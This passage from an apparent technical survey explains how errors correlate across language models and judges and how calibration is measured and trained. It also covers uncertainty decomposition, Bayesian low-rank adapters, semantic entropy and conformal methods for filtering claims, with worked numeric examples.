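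Many tasks have no such checker, and developers often use other language models as judges. Adding judges helps less if they all accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote then accepts more of these persuasive wrong answers than a single judge would, as well as more of the right ones. It raises the limit a/s only if it increases acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than acceptance of the persuasive wrong ones.

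### Errors shared between models

Combining answers from different models cannot remove errors that all the models make, just as averaging over training runs cannot remove errors common to every run. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors.

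For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, both are wrong with probability

$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

If two answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers the 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

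In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. They used 15 open-weight models and read each model's judgement of true and false claims from its internal activations. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the activations, the figure was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). A more accurate second model may therefore be a better check than a less similar one.

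Correlation also limits the value of a larger panel. If every pair of n models has error correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces variance only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

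Pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are independent. If the third model is wrong exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, the three are never all wrong together. If it is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together on a quarter of questions.

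*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In a group of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all were wrong on 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 such problems and has a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Voting among these models cannot produce the right answer on problems where none of them gives it.

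A majority vote can also be wrong when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the vote gave the weaker models as much weight as the best one.

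## When a model's probabilities match outcomes

If 70% of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, a user can safely assign the shared answer a 70% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. Base models are often calibrated, even for free-text answers, but post-training and written reasoning tend to worsen calibration.

### Measuring calibration

Let C be the confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

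$$P(Y=1\mid C=c)=c.$$

To check whether a model's probabilities match outcomes, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and draw a reliability diagram. The diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

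A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 500 easy questions and 30% of 500 hard ones. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to these answers. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The Brier score is the average of (C − Y)², so lower is better.

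| Confidence on easy and hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 80% | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The first row shows a base-rate forecaster, which gives every answer the overall success rate. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to check. The forecaster in the third row separates easy from hard questions as well as the one in the second, but its Brier score is worse than the base-rate forecaster's. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats calibration and ranking as separate goals.

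ECE also has an upward bias in small samples. If a bin holds 100 answers that each have a 70% chance of being correct, the observed share of correct answers will still differ from 70% by 3.7 percentage points on average.

### Why low log loss favours calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers and only 60% of them are right. Its average log loss on whether the answer is right is 0.696 nats, and lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The difference, 0.023 nats, is the KL divergence between a 60–40 split and a 70–30 split.

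The same correction works for a language model's probabilities over whole texts. Multiplying the probability of every text that expresses the favoured answer by 9/14, or about 0.64, and then rescaling all the probabilities lowers the favoured answer's probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. The relative probabilities of its different wordings stay the same. If the model family contains the corrected model, the original cannot be the KL projection, because the corrected model is closer to the true distribution. Calibration requires much less than matching the distribution of text, so a misspecified model can still be calibrated.

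Miscalibration adds loss that a simple correction could remove, but a miscalibrated model can still have fairly low loss overall. In the example with easy and hard questions, confidences of 95% and 40% are miscalibrated, but their log loss is 0.489 nats, well below the base-rate forecaster's 0.673.

Training only weakly discourages small errors in confidence. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of d in the confidence adds at least 2d² nats to the average loss per answer. This minimum is 0.02 nats for an error of 10 percentage points but only 0.0002 nats for a one-point error, so a model near its lowest possible loss can still be a few points off.

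### Early results on multiple-choice questions

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, and that token's probability is a natural measure of confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters in this format. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

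*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are calibrated and that training on human preferences harms that calibration.

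Some of that harm is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into 91% and 9%, without changing their order.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, use a function B that assigns each text z written in response to a question x to a group. The model's probability for group k is then

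$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} q(z\mid x),$$

where q is the model's distribution over texts. The confidence is the probability of the largest group, and the answer counts as right if the reference answer belongs to that group.

The team drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Software extracted the final result from most of the mathematical answers, and another language model extracted and grouped the rest. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

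Nothing in pre-training refers to these groups. The theory explains why calibration could appear anyway, by extending the argument about the model that is 70% confident and 60% right. Let a correction multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by e^(ετ(C)), where τ is any function of the confidence and ε is small. The expected loss then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}E[\text{loss}]\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=E\big[\tau(C)\,(C-Y)\big].$$

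If no such correction lowers the loss, this rate must be zero for every τ, so answers with confidence c must be right with probability c. The converse holds because the loss is convex in these corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping texts.

They also prove that a model can apply the correction one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group, given the tokens so far. The correction multiplies each candidate token's probability by

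$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and rescales. Suppose the model is 70% confident in Paris and the correction is e^τ = 9/14. An answer that opens with "Paris" has g = 1, so the token's probability is multiplied by 0.64. One that opens with "Rome" has g = 0, and its factor is 1. If "The" leaves the chance of ending with Paris at 70%, its factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides all three by 0.75, so "The" keeps its original probability and the correction falls on later tokens. The model therefore has to know how likely each answer is before it has written one.

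The rest of the argument is conjecture and assumes that pre-training finds every easily learned improvement in loss. An earlier theorem supports a related claim, that minimising loss over somewhat larger networks leaves no improvement that smaller networks can represent. The proof about single tokens shows that a small circuit with access to g can compute the correction, but not that gradient descent will find it. Combining these steps, Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, without needing to know which answer is right.

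### Tests on base and post-trained models

The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The team prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written reasoning followed by an answer.

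Nearly all the base models that gave short or one-sentence answers were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas in the earlier multiple-choice tests they were. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets. The table gives the calibration errors for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

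| Style of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| One sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Written reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed one minus its accuracy. The post-trained model's error was 0.947 when it answered without reasoning, so it was right on at most about 5% of these problems, even though nearly all its samples for a given problem agreed. A base model can be just as bad at mathematics and still be calibrated if its wrong samples are spread across enough different answers.

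A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models helps identify which part of post-training worsens calibration. The base model and a supervised fine-tuned version, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. This fits the theory, which relies on log loss, and the way reward training reweights answers. For example, if preference training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by seven, 60% confidence becomes 91% whether or not the answer is right more often.

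Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. Suppose 60% of samples reach the right answer on every problem and the wrong answers are scattered. The most common answer is then right nearly every time, so 60% is far too low a confidence in it. But 60% is exactly the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, so someone who reads only one answer would see no miscalibration. To give the most common answer a higher probability, the model would have to predict the result of its reasoning before writing it.

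Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small addition to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict from a question how that model's answers would be distributed. Across the three answer styles, models that learned this easily were also well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions occurred when models wrote out their reasoning. These 15 comparisons cover one model family and one dataset, so they support the explanation but don't rule out that something else about written reasoning causes poor calibration.

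### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

Estimating confidence from token probabilities requires generating only one answer, but it is only possible with access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide. The method works best when the whole answer is one token. If the model reasons in writing first, the probabilities mostly reflect the answer it has already reached. Post-trained models often give extreme values even on multiple-choice questions. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions from the MMLU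 knowledge test, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

Kadavath and colleagues used token probabilities differently, in a way that works for open questions. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. This confidence was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Showing the model several of its other answers first made it better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

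Sampling a model repeatedly and counting how often it gives each answer provides an estimate of its confidence without access to its probabilities. However, this multiplies the compute required, and small samples exaggerate confidence in the most common answer. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one makes up 69% of four samples on average and 56% of 50 samples.

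Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and the one most users see. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models have problems too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline.

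Published comparisons disagree about which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement between samples did best. It shows that the best measure can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. The wording of the prompt also matters, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

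### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reward training for reasoning usually grades answers only as right or wrong, as most benchmarks do, so the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y-(c-y)^2.$$

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

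$$p-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that highest score is p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

Other penalties can reward deliberate mistakes. The table shows the expected reward when the model states the correct probability.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier penalty | Correctness and log loss penalty | Brier penalty alone |
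|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log loss penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would score better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, the same is true whenever the model's best answer might be right but isn't certain.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The separate classifier in the table is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

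| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward produced the same ECE and AUROC as stating 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, so the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models' repeated answers does not extend to the confidence those models state.

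The models trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. Without this analysis, their ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained on the ordinary reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Later work changes what the model learns to match. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward to the meaning of answers rather than to a stated number.

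### Calibration on a new set of questions

Whether a model is calibrated depends on the questions it is asked. Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 mathematics questions, all with 70% confidence, and gets 80% of the trivia and 60% of the mathematics right. It is perfectly calibrated on the combined set, but underconfident on the trivia and overconfident on the mathematics. If a user's questions are 90% mathematics and 10% trivia, the answers given with 70% confidence will be right only 62% of the time.

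Calibration on several sets of questions at once is called multicalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of their theorem in which multicalibration requires that no correction lowers the loss, even one that differs between sets. In the example, lowering confidence on mathematics and raising it on trivia would reduce the loss by 0.024 nats per question, so training on log loss favours these separate corrections as long as the model can distinguish the sets. Trivia and mathematics are easy to distinguish, but sets that look alike and differ in difficulty are harder. Training does not favour such corrections for kinds of question that the corpus lacks.

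Experiments suggest that a change of questions can harm calibration more than ranking. With the calibration reward, AUROC was almost the same on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, at 0.69 and 0.68, while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar when they trained models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. In arithmetic, programming and story completion, the predictions still helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they could not, but they were poorly calibrated. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning for calibration improved the calibration of a measure that combines voting with stated confidence. Its ECE fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar kinds. The ECE on unfamiliar kinds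 was still higher after fine-tuning than the ECE on familiar kinds had been before it.

A model can be poorly calibrated even on a familiar subject, depending on how the questions were chosen. TruthfulQA, for instance, collects questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A model that reproduces how people write could be confident in the misconception, and Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory does not predict calibration there. A benchmark that keeps only the questions a model got wrong also makes that model poorly calibrated, because it lowers the model's accuracy without lowering its confidence.

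Someone with labelled answers from the new set can measure the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, then correct it. At a confidence of 70%, about 84 labelled answers give an estimate of the true success rate with a standard error of five percentage points. After recalibration, the models in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* had an average expected calibration error (ECE) below 5% on most benchmarks, though it was 7.4% on a set of medical questions.

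## Attaching uncertainty to a single answer

Calibration describes many answers taken together. Someone with one answer may also want to know why the model was unsure, because a vague question and a missing fact need different remedies.

### Chance, ignorance and wording

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance in the world, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and the seventh decimal place of √2 as an example of epistemic uncertainty. That digit is 5, but GPT-4o mini gave 6. Text adds uncertainty about wording, since a model can begin the same answer in several ways.

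The entropy of the next token mixes all of these. To isolate the epistemic part, researchers compare the predictions made by several plausible sets of weights, w. The standard formula, as given in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), is

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{E_w\,H[p(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

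where p(y|x) is the average of the predictions. The last term, the mutual information between the answer and the weights, measures how much the predictions disagree. The table applies the formula to two copies of a model. In every row, the averaged prediction has an entropy of one bit.

| Question | First copy | Second copy | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did a fair coin land? | Heads or tails, 50% each | The same | 1 bit | 0 |
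| Which twin was born first? | Ann, 100% | Beth, 100% | 0 | 1 bit |
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" or "It", 50% each | The same | 1 bit | 0 |

The formula identifies the missing fact about the twins, but it treats a choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" like a coin toss.

The formula can also count ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. If a person's birthday wasn't in a calibrated model's training data, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which is 8.5 bits of entropy. If every copy does this, their predictions don't differ, so the formula classes all 8.5 bits as aleatoric, although a single document stating the birthday would remove them. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition that rules this out. The copies' predictions must vary in the same way as the true distributions vary among the cases that the model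 treats alike. Each person's true distribution puts all its probability on one date, so copies that all spread their probability evenly fail the condition, even though each is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

### Whether two kinds are enough

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic doesn't suit conversation, and that researchers define the two terms in contradictory ways. Suppose a learner has narrowed the hypotheses to two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) had already accepted the algebra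 of the entropy formula but rejected its terms as measures of uncertainty.

Misspecification causes a similar dispute. More data cannot remove the error of the best model in a family, so some researchers call that error aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because a larger family could remove it.

The two kinds of estimate are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on image classifiers in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates become nearly random when the task is ambiguous.

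The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can also move during a conversation. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has several right answers until the user names a country. One follow-up question would resolve this uncertainty, which looks irreducible because no amount of training could. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous in similar ways. They concede that the old terms are still useful during training, such as when choosing which examples to label.

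Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, propose four sources instead: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the sampling procedure. Someone building a product may find it more useful to classify uncertainty by its remedy than to use either scheme. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends asking the user when the request is ambiguous, and searching for the fact or declining to answer when the model lacks knowledge.

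### Separate copies and small adapters

Training copies of a model on the same corpus with different seeds shows how much a prediction depends on chance in training, but not how a different corpus would have changed it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) therefore treats the effects of training randomness and corpus choice as separate components of uncertainty.

Training several full copies takes a lot of compute, so most recent work varies only a small addition to the weights. In low-rank adaptation, developers freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to W₀. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

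A Laplace approximation avoids training several adapters. It fits one adapter θ̂ and then treats the plausible adapters as a normal distribution around it:

$$\theta\sim N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ (F+\lambda I)^{-1}\right).$$

F is the Fisher information, so the distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. F is singular in a transformer, but the prior adds a positive constant λ that makes the sum invertible.

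If small changes in the adapter change an answer's score roughly in proportion, the score also has a normal distribution. Suppose option A scores 3 higher than option B before softmax, which gives A a probability of 95%. If that difference has a standard deviation of 2 across plausible adapters, A's average probability is only 87%. A question unlike the fine-tuning data tends to have a larger standard deviation, which lowers the average probability further.

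Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced the Laplace approximation for adapters. Their adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had about 6 million weights, so they used a compressed approximation of F, which would otherwise have had about 36 trillion entries. On a small common-sense dataset, the calibration error was 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 24.7% with three averaged adapters and 2.1% with the Laplace approximation. Accuracy was between 67% and 68% for all three.

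Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using labelled validation questions, removes much of the Laplace method's advantage. When Yang and colleagues set aside some data for it, the calibration error on the same task was 12.8% with temperature scaling and 7.8% with Laplace. On a set of difficult science questions, temperature scaling had the lower error, at 4.6% against 7.5% for Laplace. The Laplace method was also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on elementary science, its error on law questions was 24.7%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

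*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on newer Qwen3 models. The Bayesian methods helped most with little fine-tuning data, and with more data all the methods performed about equally well. On medical scans with added noise, ordinary adapters still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while most Bayesian adapters gave answers with lower confidence, though temperature scaling was again competitive. Laplace gave inconsistent results across datasets.

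| Method | Main cost | Variation it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full models | Ten times the training, storage and computation per answer | Chance in pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Ten adapters | Ten fine-tuning runs, and ten passes per prediction | Chance in fine-tuning |
| Laplace on one adapter | 1–5% more memory to fit, but far more to predict with large models | Adapters close to the fitted one |
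| Temperature scaling | Labelled validation questions | None, since it only rescales confidence |

Some Bayesian adapters need less computation. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report using about 1.2 times the usual training computation and reducing calibration error by up to 84%, on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. But all the adapter methods keep the base model fixed, so they reveal little about errors from pre-training.

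### Semantic entropy

Other methods leave the weights alone and compare repeated answers. The best known is semantic entropy, in the form that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature. They draw ten answers to a question. Software then checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so puts them in the same group. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

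$$SE=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

Here p_k is the probability of group k, or simply its share of the answers when the developer does not release probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

$$SE=0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.7}+0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 0.36+0.46+0.33\approx 1.16\text{ bits}.$$

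If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy of the exact texts is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if they all mean the same thing. Grouping the answers by meaning removes the uncertainty about wording.

If all ten answers mean Sydney, they form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten meant Canberra. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a 2024 University of Oxford press release.

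The method also sometimes flags correct answers as uncertain. Asked when a television service launched, one model gave "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in different groups, which raised the measured uncertainty even though both answers were correct. Semantic entropy can also be high when a question has several right answers, so it can't be used to tell an ambiguous question from a missing fact.

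Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact texts and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. For biographies, which make many claims, the team split each text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

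Ten answers are a small sample. In the Australian example, one of the ten has a meaning that no other answer shares, so the Good–Turing estimate gives a 10% chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. The formula ignores meanings that haven't appeared in the sample and tends to underestimate the entropy. *SENECA* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the total probability of those meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to estimate semantic entropy and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

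### Newer comparisons

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. The ranking depended on the task and on whether the models reasoned in writing, but Deg and EigV did best overall. Both measure how similar each pair of answers is, which allows for partial agreement, instead of sorting answers into strict groups. Deg is based on the average similarity, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings. Both still assign the lowest possible uncertainty when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

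Agreement between answers also did best in a larger study, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which tested four methods on 685,000 responses that up to 20 models gave to scientific questions. Only the consistency of the final answer gave well-calibrated confidence, while stated confidence and combined token probabilities both failed.

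High scores on such tests may overstate what the methods detect. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that uncertainty-based methods are best at flagging responses that already express uncertainty, which it does not count as hallucinations. In one setting, the methods missed 50.4% of what the paper calls confabulations, a category that excludes answers that vary between samples. Signals from the model's internal activations detected confabulations better than signals from its text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities to the comparison of meanings, but still finds confident, repeated errors hard to identify.

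### Conformal prediction

None of these scores guarantees how often the answers are right. Split conformal prediction can turn any score into such a guarantee by giving a set of answers instead of one. It needs a calibration sample of questions with known answers that were not used to fit the model.

The score of a candidate answer is one minus the probability the model gives it, so a low score means a good fit. The following procedure uses 99 calibration questions and an allowed error rate of 10%.

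1. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that option.

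The set contains the correct answer to a new question with a probability of at least 90%. To prove this, add the score of that answer to the other 99 and assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no higher than the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, so

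$$P(\text{correct answer in set})=P(\text{rank}\le 90)=\frac{90}{100}.$$

For n calibration questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets of answers. With fewer than nine calibration questions, a 90% guarantee requires returning every possible answer.

The 90% coverage is an average over both possible calibration samples and new questions. The true coverage varies between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for samples of size 99.

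### Removing claims from an answer

A set of possible answers suits a multiple-choice question but not a request for a biography. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meets the target. Removing a claim has the same effect as enlarging the set, because the vaguer answer that remains is compatible with more possible truths.

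They had GPT-4 split its own answers into claims. The scoring method that worked best counted the number of times a claim appeared in five other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a biography has five claims with scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scored 3 is false. The cutoff has to be above 3 to remove it, which also removes the true claims that scored 2 and 1.

Repeating this for 99 checked answers gives 99 required cutoffs, and the 90th smallest becomes the cutoff for new answers. By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim. An empty answer counts as correct, so filtering can meet any target, though it may have to delete every claim.

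On biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter raised the share by roughly 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. Mohri and Hashimoto checked only 50 answers per dataset by hand, and the error rate varied noticeably with the answers they used for calibration.

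Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, kept more of the text by combining four scores, with weights chosen to preserve as many claims as possible. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5, this kept 39% of the claims under a 90% guarantee, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone.

The second change is to vary the guarantee from answer to answer. The method estimates what probability it can guarantee while keeping about 70% of an answer's claims, and reports that probability to the user. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured frequencies. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the entire answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. GPT-3.5 also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so these guarantees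 are only as reliable as its judgements.

### Averages, shifts and agents

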